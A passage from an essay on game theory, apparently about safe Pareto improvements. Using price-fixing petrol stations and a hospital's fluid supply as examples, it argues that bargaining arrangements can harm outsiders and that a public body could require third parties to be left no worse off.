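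Even if the parties adopt an improvement, outsiders may not benefit. Suppose two petrol stations fix prices and punish each other's cheating with price wars. They could both be better off if they replaced the real price wars with simulated ones, but drivers would lose the low prices. Similarly, the manufacturer and distributor might arrange to sell undelivered fluid abroad and share the money. A lapse in their contract would then cost them less but leave the hospital just as short. If their agents became more willing to let the contract lapse, the hospital would run short more often.

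*Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities* (2026) studies trade in goods that people can copy freely. It proves that when each trader loses enough from the others having more goods, any set of exchanges that gives traders more goods and makes some better off must make others worse off. Some traders can end up worse off than if nobody had traded, even though they all take part in the market. The hospital has even less protection because it has no part in the exchange. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let outsiders bet on how a game will end, but they assume that those outsiders have no other stake in the result.

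One solution is to count outsiders when judging whether a change is safe. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) allows for this with a broader idea of a safe improvement, in which outcomes can be ranked by something other than the parties' own preferences. A public body could require that a new arrangement leave the hospital no worse off than the old one would have, however the talks end. The three-month extension would pass this test if the agents' demands stayed the same. A simulated price war would fail because drivers would pay more whenever it replaced a real one.

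But no arrangement that has to benefit both firms can cover every precaution worth taking. The firms turned down the $5,000 precaution in the supply example because most of its value went to the hospital. Unless the hospital pays enough towards it, the precaution leaves at least one firm worse off, so it can't be a safe Pareto improvement for them. Requiring the firms to pay for it would impose a burden on them, which a public body would have to justify by the hospital's reliance on the supply or the danger to its patients.
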